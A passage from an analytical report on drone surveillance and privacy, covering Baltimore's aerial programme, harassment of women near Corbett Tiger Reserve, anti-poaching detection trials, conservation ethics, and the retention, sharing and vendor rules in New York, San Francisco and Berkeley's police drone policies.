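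### What a small drone can do by comparison

One drone covers far less ground. Pointed straight down from 120 metres, the wide camera in the previous section's example covers about 216 by 162 metres. Covering the area in one Baltimore picture would take about 2,400 such drones.

By the same formula, a camera pointed towards the horizon instead would record people at Baltimore's 2.7 pixels per metre from about 800 metres away. In a park or a large square, one drone could therefore record most of a crowd in at least as much detail as the Baltimore aircraft did. Buildings would block much of the view in an ordinary street, and software would work poorly at the far edge, where a person is less than five pixels tall.

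The drone's zoom camera may be able to read a number plate or capture a face, while Baltimore did this with ground cameras, not its aircraft. The drone's tracking software can also follow many people at once during filming, whereas Baltimore's analysts needed at least two hours to trace each hour of one person's movements. The dissenters had treated slow manual tracking as one reason why the programme was less intrusive than phone records.

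Automatic tracking also complicates limits on storage, because the recorded paths can be kept after the video is deleted. If one position takes 12 bytes, recording the positions of 1,000 people every second for an hour would take 43 megabytes. A limit like Baltimore's 45 days would therefore have to cover the paths as well as the video.

A network of docked drones, which wait in charging boxes around a city and take off by remote command, could extend tracking over a wider area. Software can already hand off tracking of an object from one drone to the next. But drones that fly only to emergency calls record scattered places and times, so they don't create the continuous record that troubled the judges. Repeated flights over the same few streets would come closer to such a record, especially if the operator stored and joined the paths. The Baltimore example shows what a continuous record could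 reveal, but it is only indirect evidence about small drones.

Larger equipment has also improved. An early army system weighed 1,500 pounds (680 kilograms) and covered 25 square kilometres. A later one weighs less than 85 pounds (39 kilograms) and covers 113 square kilometres. It is still too heavy for a police drone the size of the X10, but a tethered balloon can carry it for weeks.

### Does it keep people away from protests?

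Police and federal agencies have used aircraft to watch protests. The auditors cite the FBI's flights over Baltimore with thermal and night-vision cameras in 2015, after Freddie Gray's death in police custody. In 2020 the Department of Homeland Security flew helicopters, planes and drones over protests in 15 cities. The auditors found no sign that the 2020 Baltimore programme targeted political activity, but its aircraft would have photographed any daytime march in the area they covered.

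The Baltimore activists said the programme made them less free to associate. In its November 2020 ruling, the three-judge panel called it "a stretch" to suggest that appearing as a dot would deter people. Neither side had data on whether the flights kept people from protesting or meeting, such as attendance at meetings before and during the flights.

The available data measure opinion. The Baltimore Police Department's *Aerial Investigation Research (AIR) Pilot Program Mid Term Review* counts 63 complaints, of which 43 were about noise, 3 about pollution and 17 about the programme itself. The University of Baltimore's *Schaefer Center Report Finds Signs of Local Support for City's Aerial Investigation* summarises an early survey that found some public support. Neither result rules out a deterrent effect, since people can support the flights and still avoid a particular meeting, and those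 who most fear the police may be the least likely to complain to them. Community leaders told the auditors they worried most that police would use the programme disproportionately against Black and brown residents. A deterrent effect is plausible but remains a prediction.

### Do drones add anything new?

David Sella-Villa, then a state privacy official in South Carolina, argues in *Drones and Data* (2021) that worries about drones and privacy are largely misplaced. In his view, a drone combines aircraft, radio control and cameras, all of which courts have already considered. He considers drones distinctive only where they can lawfully capture something that a person on the ground, a neighbour at an upstairs window, a plane or a satellite could not, and he finds few such places. He argues that the larger problem is what happens to the data. Drone software often sends footage to its maker,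 and American law gives people little control over information about them that a business holds. He counts more than 150 state and local drone provisions and concludes that very few address this problem.

The Baltimore case supports part of his argument. The police tracked people without drones, and the harm came from storing the pictures and combining them with other records. The majority judges also considered it incidental that the cameras were in the air.

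But his conclusion depends on a narrow definition of privacy as freedom from unwanted visual observation in and around the home, so following somebody through the streets doesn't count as a violation. He also assumes a civilian operator who obeys the law and a camera that records only visible light, whereas police drones such as the X10 also carry thermal cameras. He defends assuming a civilian operator by arguing that police may generally do what a private citizen may. That argument works for a single photograph, but few citizens could compile a searchable record of people's movements across a city.

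His comparison with older technologies also leaves out cost. Following someone for weeks used to take so many officers that police rarely did it, and even the Baltimore programme needed aircraft, a team of analysts and a budget of about $3.7 million. Cheap drones with tracking software remove much of that expense. His argument is therefore persuasive for a single flight over a garden but much weaker for repeated flights whose tracks the operator keeps.

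## Whom do drones record over farms and wildlife areas?

Drones record fewer people over a forest or field than over a city street, which can make each person easier to identify. A forest guard who knows the nearby villages may recognise a woman by her clothes, her companions and the path she takes, even in footage far too coarse for face recognition. The evidence from wildlife areas comes mainly from one detailed study of people living beside an Indian tiger reserve and from research on fixed wildlife cameras. There is much less evidence from farms, and most of it concerns what could happen.

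### What women near Corbett Tiger Reserve described

Women from the villages around Corbett Tiger Reserve, in the northern Indian state of Uttarakhand, have a legal right to collect firewood and grass in parts of the forest. Many also go there to get away from violent husbands or disapproving in-laws, and to sing, smoke and talk freely with other women. Trishant Simlai, a social scientist at the University of Cambridge, spent 14 months interviewing 270 local people, according to the university. He told Mongabay India in 2025 that the fieldwork ran from October 2018 to December 2019. He and his Cambridge colleague Chris Sandbrook published the study in November 2024.

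The forest department uses both drones and camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when something moves in front of them. The study describes different effects for each, though news reports often did not distinguish between them.

On several occasions, someone deliberately flew a drone close to and above women of the Van Gujjar, a pastoralist community, as they carried firewood and grass home on their heads. The frightened women dropped their loads and ran for cover, according to a passage of the study in Down To Earth's *Wildlife camera traps monitoring local women, altering how they experience forest*. According to the university's summary, forest rangers flew drones this way to scare women away from resources they were entitled to collect. In NDTV's *Wildlife Cameras Surveil Women Without Consent In Corbett National Park* (2024), a local man complains of a drone flying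 over the place where women from his village relieve themselves, and asks whether the rangers would dare do this in upper-caste villages.

In The Independent's *Wildlife camera traps used to spy on and harass women*, Simlai said the drone team asked the headman's permission before flying over villages dominated by landowners or upper castes, but flew without asking over villages where everyone was Dalit, the group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy.

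None of this depended on object detection or even recording, because a drone overhead was enough to frighten the women. Software that finds people and keeps the camera on them would make such flights easier, since rangers would no longer need to search the forest by eye. The reported incidents don't show that the rangers had such software.

Most of the lasting changes in the women's behaviour came from the camera traps. Women told Simlai that they fall silent when they see one, because they don't know who is watching or whether it records sound. They normally sing and talk loudly to avoid surprising tigers and elephants. Some avoid the cameras by walking through denser forest, where they are more likely to run into elephants. Ray reports in *Misuse of camera traps, drones to pry into lives* that others stop to adjust their clothes in case a camera photographs their legs, which leaves them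 less time to collect wood.

The women had reason to worry about the pictures. In 2017 a camera trap photographed an autistic woman from a marginalised caste as she relieved herself in the forest. Young men with temporary jobs in the forest department shared the picture on WhatsApp and Facebook, and people from her village then burned every camera trap they could find. A ranger told the researchers that staff had reported a couple to the police after a camera caught them being intimate. *Wildlife monitoring tech used to harass, spy on women in India* (2024), an Agence France-Presse report, describes both incidents. It adds that a tiger killed one of the women Simlai had interviewed, who had told him in 2019 that the cameras were pushing her into unfamiliar parts of the forest. Her death fits the danger the women described, but it doesn't show that the cameras caused the attack.

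According to Mongabay's *Camera traps, drones meant for wildlife can spy on women* (2024), one woman ran to the nearest camera trap when her husband was drunk and violent so that it would record him.

### How the reserve's officials responded

Saket Badola, the reserve's field director, called the allegations "absurd". He told The Independent that staff use drones mainly for rescues and for tracking animals that approach villages, and that no villager had ever complained. ETV Bharat's *'We Feel Free In Forest But...'* (2024) reports that R. K. Mishra, the state's chief wildlife official, announced an investigation but denied that the study showed any misuse of the cameras.

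According to Free Press Journal's *Privacy Violations At Corbett Tiger Reserve Spark Outrage Over Surveillance Practices*, the department put Badola himself in charge of the investigation, and Mishra accused Simlai of breaking the terms of his research permit by not sharing sensitive findings. Simlai says the permit was for a different study, about forest staff, and that he needed no permission to interview people in villages outside the reserve.

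The lack of complaints is only weak evidence that nothing happened. The department regards some of the villages as encroachments on the forest, and Simlai expects that it would first ask a woman who complained what she was doing there. Mishra's response gives this some support, since he said that people were not allowed in the areas with camera traps and that officials were looking into how the women had got in.

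The interviews are good evidence of how the women felt and what they did differently, but weaker evidence of how often rangers flew drones at people. They can't show whether the pilots were following orders. Much of the account could be checked against the department's flight logs, if it kept them. Simlai has objected to headlines suggesting the state had ordered its staff to spy on villagers, and points out that his paper never uses the word "spy".

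### Drones that search for poachers

Anti-poaching drones are supposed to find people. Sandbrook (2015), in *The social implications of using drones for biodiversity conservation*, cites a proposal to photograph number plates on public roads outside protected areas, in case a vehicle later turns up in an investigation. This would record every driver on the road. He also cites a publication that gives detailed instructions for covertly watching suspected hunters.

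Anti-poaching drones are meant to go unnoticed, since poachers who hear one can hide. Sandbrook notes that people on the ground may never notice a fixed-wing drone several hundred metres up, whereas a drone with rotors is noisy and flies low. The first can record people without their knowledge, and the second can frighten them. He adds that a ranger on foot can stop and explain his presence to a passer-by, but a drone can't.

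Detection software appeals to anti-poaching teams because poachers can kill a rhino and remove its horn within five minutes, so a ranger who looks away from the video feed may miss the chance to stop them. In *An Evaluation of the Factors Affecting ‘Poacher’ Detection with Drones*, Doull, Chalmers and colleagues (2021) tested how well people and software find somebody hidden in woodland.

Researchers flew a drone over the Issa Valley in western Tanzania in March 2020, near the end of the rainy season, when the trees were in full leaf. In each of 20 flights, five volunteers played poachers in a plot of about 30 by 30 metres. They walked between four marked spots, from open ground to dense tree cover, and stood still for ten seconds at each. The drone hovered at 50 metres on all but two flights, pointing its camera straight down for the first half of the flight and at 45 degrees for the second.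 The team used a thermal camera at dawn and dusk and a colour camera at midday.

The researchers then took 1,400 stills from the videos. Five people with no experience in such work searched them, and so did a neural network the team had trained on about 6,000 aerial pictures of people, cars and African animals.

| Camera | Share of people found by human viewers | Share found by software | Human viewers' false alarms | Software's false alarms |
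|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal, dawn and dusk | 69% | 73% | 168 | 1,059 |
| Colour, midday | 40% | 14% | 58 | 33 |

The software did slightly better than the human viewers on thermal pictures but raised six times as many false alarms. On colour pictures it missed six people in seven. It analysed all the pictures in a few minutes, and recording its results took at most two hours, whereas the viewers needed about 35 hours.

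Tree cover made people harder to find for both viewers and software. A trained viewer could have spotted only 331 of the roughly 2,800 appearances that the human viewers missed, so most of the missed people were hidden and better software would not have found them. Volunteers were as hard to find walking as standing, but the researchers point out that still pictures don't show movement, which a viewer watching video might notice.

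The best camera angle depended on the camera. A thermal camera worked better pointing straight down, because leaves stay cool and a warm body shows through the gaps between them. From the side, warm tree trunks can hide a person or look like one. In colour pictures, human viewers found more people at 45 degrees, especially people in bright T-shirts. The angle made no significant difference to the software.

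Human viewers found fewer people at dusk than at dawn, probably because the ground and rocks were still warm. The software raised significantly more false alarms in pictures with a lot of rock.

About 77% of the software's thermal detections were real people, but this share would be much lower on patrol. Five people were taking part whenever the drone filmed, while a drone over a large reserve would mostly film places without people. The software raised about one false alarm per thermal picture, so at the same threshold almost every alert on patrol would be false. The experiment used a low-resolution thermal camera and a detector from 2020 in a single small plot. Its figures are weak evidence of what the best current detectors can do, but people hidden under leaves remain a problem.

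The privacy problem would remain even with a perfect detector, because the software labels people without distinguishing poachers from anyone else. In a thermal image, a woman carrying firewood at dawn looks the same as a hunter, and dawn is both the best time for thermal imaging and a time when poachers are often active. A ranger still has to decide what each person is doing, and Simlai's interviews show how harmful those decisions can be where officials already treat local people as intruders.

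*WildDrone* (Lundquist, Afridi and colleagues, 2026) describes an EU-funded research network that plans to look for poachers indirectly, by watching how wild animals react to people nearby. This might reduce the need to film people directly, but a herd may also run from a herder or a tourist. The network also wants drones with onboard vision that can spot an animal and fly closer to take pictures good enough to recognise the individual animal. Anyone standing near it would appear in the same detail. Lundquist and colleagues say people in conservation often still regard drones as unreliable, time-consuming and expensive, so these risks lie mostly in the future.

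### People recorded by accident

Wildlife researchers call the people their equipment unintentionally records "human bycatch", after the unwanted animals caught in fishing nets. The best figures come from camera traps. In *Human Bycatch*, Sandbrook, Luque-Lora and Adams (2018) sent a questionnaire to 973 addresses of researchers who had published camera-trap studies and received 235 responses, covering projects in 65 countries.

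Nine in ten respondents said they had photographed people in their latest project, although only 8.1% had intended to. In almost a quarter of projects, people appeared in at least 10% of the pictures. About a third of respondents had pictures of something that they or the person photographed seemed to consider private.

Accidental pictures were sometimes used. Of all respondents, 44.3% had used images of people doing something illegal, more than five times the share who had intended to photograph anyone. Sandbrook and his co-authors treat this as surveillance, whatever the camera's original purpose. Among their respondents, 34% thought that photographing people could help conservation, and 24% thought it could do harm.

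These figures don't apply directly to drones. A camera trap photographs everyone who walks past one spot, often from a few metres away, for weeks. A survey drone usually flies back and forth at a constant height. *Responsible drone use in biodiversity conservation*, a guide for conservation organisations, compares this pattern to mowing a lawn. The drone covers more ground than a camera trap but passes over each person briefly and from further away. A drone that follows animals would be more like a camera trap, since it stays in one area for longer and may film the people there repeatedly.

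### What conservation researchers propose, and what projects do

In 2021 Sandbrook, Clark and colleagues, in *Principles for the socially responsible use of conservation monitoring technology and data*, proposed seven principles for drones, camera traps and other equipment that may record people:

1. Acknowledge that the technology can affect people.
2. Use it only when it is necessary and proportionate to the conservation problem.
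3. Assess all its possible effects on people.
4. Consult those it may record and seek their consent.
5. Be open about its use and accountable for it.
6. Respect people's rights and vulnerabilities.
7. Protect the data.

The second and most important principle requires a project to define its purpose, show that no less intrusive method would do, and weigh the benefit against possible harm before using a drone. Under the third, a project may decide not to fly at all. The fourth has a large exception, because Sandbrook and Clark's group accept that law enforcement may justify recording people without consent. Anti-poaching flights would usually fall under this exception, so people filmed by mistake would have little say.

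Consent is also difficult in practice. A village council may agree to a survey that some residents oppose, and it is sometimes unclear who can speak for an area. Around Corbett, some men welcomed the camera traps because they wanted to know what their wives were doing in the forest, so a headman's permission would not have protected the women.

The principles have gained some force through academic publishing. In January 2023 the editors of ten conservation journals adopted a guideline on research with drones, camera traps and other devices that could record people, and agreed to reject papers that didn't show due consideration of the social effects. Sandbrook, Fisher and colleagues (2023), who announced the guideline in *The role of journals in supporting the socially responsible use*, explain that it applies whether or not a project intends to record people. It has less influence on a forest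 department, which can fly drones for years without needing to publish a paper.

The Snow Leopard Trust's *Snow Leopard researchers call for ethical standards for wildlife camera trapping* announces a code that covers two duties that can conflict, respecting the privacy of people in the pictures and reporting illegal activity. *Principles for navigating responsible use of AI for conservation* adds that it is hard to trace or remove someone's data from a model after training. Deleting a picture of a villager would therefore not undo its use in training a detector.

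Before these proposals, few projects had any rules. In the 2018 survey, 26.6% of respondents had decided in advance what to do with pictures of people, 6.3% said they didn't share or publish them, and 1.6% said they avoided identifying people, for instance by blurring. Software can now find and hide people in footage automatically.

Two recent papers describe better practice. For *A year-long camera-trap dataset for assessing spatial occurrence and diel activity*, Jeon and Lim used pictures of people in a South Korean forest only to measure human disturbance, and shared none that identified anyone. For *Occupancy Baselines and Temporal Trends of Threatened Mammal Communities*, Herranz Muñoz, Sophatt and colleagues used such pictures only for counting and stored them securely. In describing these measures, neither team mentions asking the people for consent.

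*Chimpanzees balance resources and risk in an anthropogenic landscape of fear* describes a project that asked local people before placing cameras in a national park in Guinea-Bissau. The researchers met the regional chief, a village committee and individual farmers, and explained what would trigger a camera and how much it could see. Their university's ethics committee had approved the handling of pictures of people in 2016, so a careful project could take these steps well before the 2021 principles. These examples show that the principles are workable, but they all involve camera traps and researchers describing their own conduct, so they don't show how many drone projects follow the principles.

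Telling residents about a project may not win their trust. In the 2018 survey, respondents who had informed local residents reported about as much interference with their cameras as those who hadn't. Sandbrook and his co-authors suggest that residents may not believe the stated purpose, or may be angry about something else, such as land rights.

A more ambitious answer is to give residents control of the drones. Sandbrook and Clark's group cite Indigenous communities in Guyana who helped build drones and used them to map their own farmland. Simlai now works with Van Gujjar people, members of the community that fled from drones at Corbett, who use drones and satellite images to document their claims to forest land.

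### Farm workers and neighbours

The Chinese manufacturer DJI estimated that about 400,000 of its agricultural drones were in use worldwide at the end of 2024. Many of these spray crops, and the estimate doesn't show how many record people or run software that could detect them.

Workers are the people most likely to appear in crop footage. The fruit-counting system described earlier could follow pickers along a row if it had a detector for people. A drone flying 15 metres above an orchard with the example camera from the earlier section would record nearly 150 pixels per metre, above the level the surveillance standard sets for following people's movements. The employer wouldn't need face recognition to identify the pickers, because the work rota already shows who was in each row. The footage could then show how fast each person worked and how long they rested.

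The risk to farm workers is inferred from what the equipment can do, not from documented harm. The nearest evidence comes from conservation. Sandbrook and Clark's group cite Simlai's then unpublished findings that tracking devices had distressed some conservation staff and may have exposed them to more danger. A drone that measured farm workers' work could distress them too, especially if they had no union or feared losing their jobs, but the conservation findings can't show how often that happens.

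Farm drones record neighbours because the camera's view extends past the fence. If the example's wide camera flew along a boundary at 120 metres, pointing straight down, the picture would extend about 108 metres into the neighbour's land. Somebody in the garden would be around nine pixels wide, which is too few to recognise a stranger, but the farmer probably knows who lives there, and repeated flights could show when the family was away. The evidence for neighbours also rests on geometry and stated concern. Showing actual harm would take records of what farmers keep, or investigated complaints.

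### The farmer as the person under observation

Drones can also put farmers' own privacy at risk. A farmer who maps a field with a drone may send the pictures to a software company, and Sella-Villa's objection that drone data often goes to the manufacturer applies on farms as much as in towns. The pictures may reveal crop yields, livestock numbers or breaches of environmental rules. On a family farm, such information is about an identifiable person even if nobody is in the picture.

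The available figures on farmers' attitudes concern satellites. Sandbrook's 2015 review cites a survey of British and Australian farmers about using satellite images to check whether they were obeying the law. Most accepted this in principle, yet 75% of the British farmers and 58% of the Australians agreed that it was an invasion of their privacy. Farmers might object more strongly to drones, which can show people as well as fields, but less to drones they own and control. The survey doesn't show whether either is true, and it predates the current generation of drones.

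The same review raises the question of whether a scientist whose research drone happens to record a farmer clearing forest illegally should tell the authorities. University ethics rules usually address such dilemmas for interviews, where the farmer has agreed to take part, but a farmer under a drone may not know that the research exists.

### Inspectors and immigration agents

The clearest documented use of drones over rural homes is by government inspectors. Sonoma County, a wine-growing area north of San Francisco, began using drones in 2019 to look for illegal cannabis cultivation. In June 2025 the ACLU's Northern California branch sued the county on behalf of three residents. The suit alleges that the county later used drones to look for ordinary building and land-use violations and photographed people's homes and gardens without warrants.

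Although these are the residents' allegations, the case is stronger evidence than the concerns about workers and neighbours, because it involves an actual programme and named people who say its drones filmed their property. It concerns rural homes more than working farms, and inspectors can look for an unpermitted building without software that detects people. Anyone outdoors may still appear in the pictures, as villagers do in wildlife surveys, but these pictures go straight into an enforcement file.

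Drones used for immigration enforcement could have much more serious consequences for the people filmed. In July 2025 federal agents arrested more than 300 people in raids on two sites of Glass House Farms, a cannabis grower in southern California. US Customs and Border Protection has confirmed that it flew its own large Predator drones over Los Angeles in June, during protests against immigration raids. Farm workers without legal status therefore have good reason to fear a drone over a field, whoever is flying it.

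But a raid on a farm does not show that a drone found the workers, and the Los Angeles flights were over a city rather than farmland. Some people fear that a farm's own crop footage could end up with immigration agents, though this harm has not been documented. It is plausible because agents could ask a farmer or a software company for stored video, and the place and time of a recording may be enough to identify someone on a small crew.

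## What do police drone programmes do with the people they film?

A police drone flying to an emergency call may film the neighbours as well as the suspect, and the department largely decides how long to keep the video. New York's police keep all footage for 39 months, while San Francisco's must delete footage with no value as evidence within 30 days. Neither city requires software to blur bystanders. These rules are well documented because the departments publish them, but there is much less independent evidence about whether officers follow them or whether the flights reduce crime.

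### A thousand agencies with permission to fly

Drone as first responder programmes launch drones from docks, often on the roofs of public buildings, and officers can watch the video before they reach the scene. American rules normally require pilots to keep a drone in sight, so a department needs a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waiver to fly one from a desk.

The FAA granted 976 such waivers between 2018, when the first programme began, and April 2025, when it simplified the process. By February 2026, more than 1,000 police, fire and other public safety agencies had obtained one under the new process, according to Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026), a reprint of an article by Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. A waiver shows an agency's interest but doesn't confirm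 that its drones are flying. The two figures can't be added together because an agency may hold both an old waiver and a new one.

Many more departments fly drones the ordinary way, with a pilot at the scene. According to Axios' *How San Francisco police use AI-powered drones* (2025), 1,500 police and sheriff's departments had drones of any kind by late 2024, up 150% since 2018.

Some programmes are growing fast. Police1's *Keep our community safe* (2026) reports that Orlando's police sent out drones more than 900 times in about eight months of testing. San Francisco's fleet grew from 6 drones to 63 in roughly a year, and KQED (2026) reported in July that the city's police drones had already flown more in 2026 than in all of 2025.

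### What police gain from them

The best-supported benefit of police drones is speed. In Chula Vista, California, drones arrive after about 3.5 minutes on average and patrol cars after about 8. The drone gets there first in 74% of the calls it is sent to, and police in Brookhaven, Georgia, report 72%. These figures appear in the Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Regular Meeting Agenda Packet* (2026). The board, a civilian body that oversees the city's police, had asked the Criminal Law & Justice Center at UC Berkeley's law school to check the claims behind a local proposal to buy drones.

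The centre rated the evidence on speed as strong. The departments reported the numbers themselves, but arrival times are easy to log, and a drone can fly straight over traffic. The size of the advantage is less certain, because a department may send drones mainly to calls close to a launch site.

A drone that arrives before officers can change what they do. In one Chula Vista case, someone reported a man with a gun at a taco shop. The drone's pilot saw that he was holding a lighter, so officers approached him without drawing their weapons. The centre found no study showing that drones reduce the use of force in general.

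Police also point to calls that a drone resolves before any officer arrives. Chula Vista reports this for about 25% of drone responses, and Elizabeth, New Jersey, for 21% of 1,400 calls in 2022. These percentages are weaker evidence than the arrival times. About two thirds of Chula Vista's flights began with a request from an officer instead of an emergency call, and the departments didn't link flights to the outcome of each call. A dispatcher might also have closed some calls by telephone.

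Resolving a call this way reduces privacy, which the percentages don't measure. The drone has filmed someone the police then decided they did not need to visit. In New York, that video would stay on file for more than three years.

### Do they solve or prevent crime?

San Francisco's police credit drones with a large part in the city's falling crime. KTVU's *Growing privacy concerns over SFPD drone program* (2026) reports police figures showing that crime fell 25% in 2025 and a further 20% in 2026 up to the time of the report. But the city also gained plate readers and surveillance cameras in this period, so these figures can't show how much the drones contributed. Robberies also fell sharply in Berkeley, which had no first-responder drones, from 386 in 2023 to 221 in 2024.

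The Berkeley law centre tried a more direct test using San Francisco's clearance rates. It compared how much each rate rose from 2023 to 2024 with how much it rose from 2024 to 2025, as drone flights increased. The second rise was on average 0.6 percentage points larger than the first for robbery, assault and burglary, to which police often send drones, and 5.9 points larger for rape, arson and larceny, to which they rarely do.

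Arson accounts for the whole gap that seems to count against the drones. The second rise in arson was 19.5 points larger than the first. Without arson, the average for the comparison group is −0.9 points, and the drone group has the better result. Larceny is also a poor comparison, because American crime statistics normally count thefts from vehicles as larceny, and San Francisco sends drones to those. The centre warned that its comparison could not establish cause, and the figures neither support nor refute the police's claim.

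Chula Vista credits its drones with helping in more than 950 arrests between 2018 and 2021. The figure doesn't show how many of those arrests officers would have made anyway.

### Where the drones go

Chula Vista's policy limits first-responder drone flights to the two most urgent classes of call, but the law centre reports that logged flights often concern offences related to homelessness. An analysis by the magazine Government Technology, cited by Techdirt, found that the city's drones often went to low-risk calls, including complaints about loud music.

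San Francisco police most often fly drones in response to stolen vehicles, burglaries, robberies, people with guns and fights. But they also flew them for more than five hours each over the Pride celebrations in June 2024 and a skateboarding event the next month, and three times over the Outside Lands music festival. A flight over a festival can record thousands of people who are not suspected of a crime.

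The centre's maps show San Francisco's flights concentrated in a few areas, including the Tenderloin and Bayview, where many residents are poor or belong to minorities. People who live in these areas are therefore more likely to appear in the footage. The maps don't account for the number of emergency calls from each area, so they can't show that police choose flight locations unfairly.

A flight log gives the place, time and stated reason for a flight, but not whom the camera followed. Only the video would show that, and police seldom release it. Chula Vista refused a journalist's 2021 request for drone footage, claiming that all of it was part of criminal investigations, but a California appeal court rejected that blanket exemption. San Francisco's police post some drone videos on social media to show residents that the technology works, according to ABC7 News' *A look at SFPD's new drone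 program*, so the public mostly sees successes.

### The video that San Francisco's police did not mean to show

In June 2026, two security researchers, Sam Curry and Maik Robert, found a public web address showing live video from five San Francisco police drones. The address had been open for roughly six months, according to DroneXL (2026). Anyone who had it could see colour and thermal pictures, the drones' locations, and the names and email addresses of six pilots.

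The researchers saved 48 hours of the stream, including more than three hours of flights, and gave it to WIRED. In one recording, drones and officers close in on a man over a suspected theft from a vehicle, and officers take him to the ground. An ACLU analyst who watched the flights for the magazine called drones a very powerful surveillance technology. Lipton thinks the leak showed how easily a drone can watch innocent people for minutes without their noticing.

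Neither encryption nor deletion would have protected the people in this video. Skydio, which made the drones, encrypts the radio and mobile links, but that doesn't help when a web page plays the video to any visitor. San Francisco's 30-day retention limit applies to the police's copies, so a stranger who recorded the stream could keep it indefinitely.

### What New York's policy allows

The New York Police Department flies several drone models, including the Skydio X10 described earlier, and streams their video to officers' phones. NYPD's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), a policy revised on 4 February, allows police to send drones as first responders to searches for missing people, gunshot-detection alerts, robberies, serious thefts and other crimes in progress. Police may also use drones to monitor crowds at large events, and a senior chief can approve other purposes.

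The policy allows "object recognition", which here means detection and tracking, to follow a person or vehicle when a drone is assisting in a pursuit. A pilot has to supervise. Limiting tracking to pursuits appears to rule out tracking everybody in a square to see who does something suspicious. But the policy doesn't define a pursuit or set a maximum duration. Its retention rule covers video and doesn't mention the paths that tracking software can produce.

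Face recognition does not run on the drones, but according to a footnote, police may take a still image from the recorded video and submit it for face recognition under a separate policy. Keeping face recognition off the drones prevents them from checking a whole crowd against a database during a flight, but it makes little difference to a person whose image is matched later. Biometric Update's *Police drone programs raise questions about use of AI, facial recognition* describes this later matching as a more immediate risk than live face recognition from the air, because many rules cover the flight but not what happens to the pictures afterwards.

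An earlier draft of the policy stated that the drones use no artificial intelligence or machine learning. The department removed that sentence, saying that public comments had pointed to a lack of standard definitions. The change made the policy more accurate, since tracking software of this kind normally relies on neural networks. However, the policy still does not describe the AI the drones use, so New Yorkers have to infer it from a passage on "autonomous features". That passage also mentions drones flying back and forth along a beach to look for dangerous conditions, which is closer to patrol than to answering a call.

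Officers can film areas open to public view without a warrant, but except in an emergency they need one to film places where people can reasonably expect privacy, such as the inside of a home.

### How three cities' rules compare

The San Francisco Police Department's draft policy of 30 June 2026, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations*, allows police to fly drones in a much broader range of situations than New York's policy does. Officers may use a drone "in any situation in which a member may be deployed", apart from a short list of prohibited purposes. Pilots may also close a call without sending anyone to the scene.

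Berkeley's March 2026 draft lists each permitted use. Members of the Berkeley Police Accountability Board proposed tightening the draft, and the table gives their main change in brackets.

| | New York (in force) | San Francisco (draft) | Berkeley (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software analysis | Tracking in pursuits; no face recognition on the drone, but police may submit stills | No rule | No face recognition or other biometric analysis on the drone; no rule on tracking |
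| Filming on the way to a call | No rule | No specific rule; pilots take "reasonable precautions" over private areas | Camera points at the horizon until the drone arrives |
| Keeping video | 39 months, longer for legal cases | 30 days; at least two years if relevant to a case | 60 days (board: 7 days); longer for evidence |
| Sharing | Other agencies may request video, but not for immigration enforcement; outsiders may get temporary access to the live feed | With partner agencies, within the law and existing agreements | Case by case for an active investigation, or under a warrant or court order |
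| Reading number plates | No rule | No rule | No rule in the policy, but the proposed vendor contract includes it |
| Automatic redaction | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Public flight records | Quarterly, on the department's website | Annual report | Within 14 days of each flight |

San Francisco already publishes a log of its drone flights, which let outsiders count them, but the draft requires only the annual report. An earlier San Francisco order, which the law centre quotes, also barred police from collecting drone video solely to monitor protests and other constitutionally protected activity. The draft has no equivalent, though it does forbid monitoring people because of characteristics such as race or religion. *EFF to San Francisco Police* (Lipton and Hussain, 2026) calls the draft "grossly inadequate" and warns that it could lead to general surveillance of the city.

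Berkeley's horizon rule reduces filming of the ground on the way to a call but doesn't prevent it, contrary to the draft's description. With the wide camera from the earlier example, a drone flying at 120 metres would still film the ground starting about 180 metres ahead. A person at that distance would be around 21 pixels tall, large enough for a detector to find but too small for anyone to recognise their face.

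None of the three cities requires police to hide bystanders with software, as police in Paris have tried to do. Without such software, an officer who opens a video to look at one suspect also sees everyone else in it.

### How long should police keep the video?

The Berkeley board's case for a seven-day retention limit starts from the police's own reasons for buying drones. Checking whether a call is genuine, finding a fleeing suspect and making sure a building is empty all depend on live video, so a recording that contains no evidence has no further purpose after the flight. The board also argues that immigration authorities can't obtain deleted video, even with a valid warrant. A long retention period lets police search old recordings for things they had no reason to look for at the time.

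There are reasons to keep video longer. Some victims report crimes late, and people who want to complain about an officer or defend themselves in court may not know for weeks that a drone filmed them. Seven days would often be too short, but 60 days, or San Francisco's 30, would cover many such cases. New York's policy doesn't explain why it needs to keep every recording for 39 months, about 40 times San Francisco's limit.

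Deletion rules also work only for video that police classify as having no value as evidence. Baltimore's 45-day limit failed because the police tied most days' pictures to some case. A drone films a much smaller area, so its recordings are less likely to contain an unrelated crime, but somebody still has to decide which ones count as evidence. The law centre reports that San Francisco's police review recordings after each flight. It also found two different limits for ordinary footage in Chula Vista. The department's FAQ gives a year or less, and a local television investigation gives 90 days. The centre could not find a public written policy that settled the matter.

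### What the vendor may do with it

Berkeley's police wanted to buy first-responder drones through Flock Safety, an American company known for its number-plate cameras. They already used Flock's plate readers and planned to use its fixed cameras too. The packet includes a draft contract covering several Flock products.

Under the contract, Flock's service includes automatic plate detection, alerts, and image search and sharing. Flock's software can also describe a car by its colour, make, bumper stickers or roof rack, and compare plates with lists of wanted vehicles. The general terms don't make clear which of these functions would apply to drone video, though adding plate reading to a drone takes little extra software. According to Techdirt, Flock turned its own drones into "flying ALPRs" (automated licence plate readers) in 2025. Berkeley's draft drone policy limits what drones collect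 to video and flight data, but plate-reading software can be run on that video later.

Under the draft contract, Berkeley owns the footage. Flock deletes it after 30 days unless the order form sets a different period, so the board's seven-day limit would have to appear on the order form as well as in the policy. Flock may disclose footage to outsiders only if the law requires it, and must first notify the city, where it legally can, and obtain its written consent, though the city's refusal would not cancel a court order. These terms are stricter than Flock's published policy on plate data, which, according to the board's draft letter, allows disclosure that the company considers reasonably necessary.

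One clause gives Flock a permanent right to use anonymised footage to improve its products. The contract defines anonymised data as data from which nobody can be identified, directly or indirectly, but doesn't specify how to achieve this. That standard is hard to meet with video, because blurring every face would not be enough if a viewer could still identify someone by following them from their front door to their workplace.

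The law centre had recommended that the city store all footage on systems it controls and give the vendor no access. The draft contract instead lets Flock host footage in the cloud and use other companies to do so.

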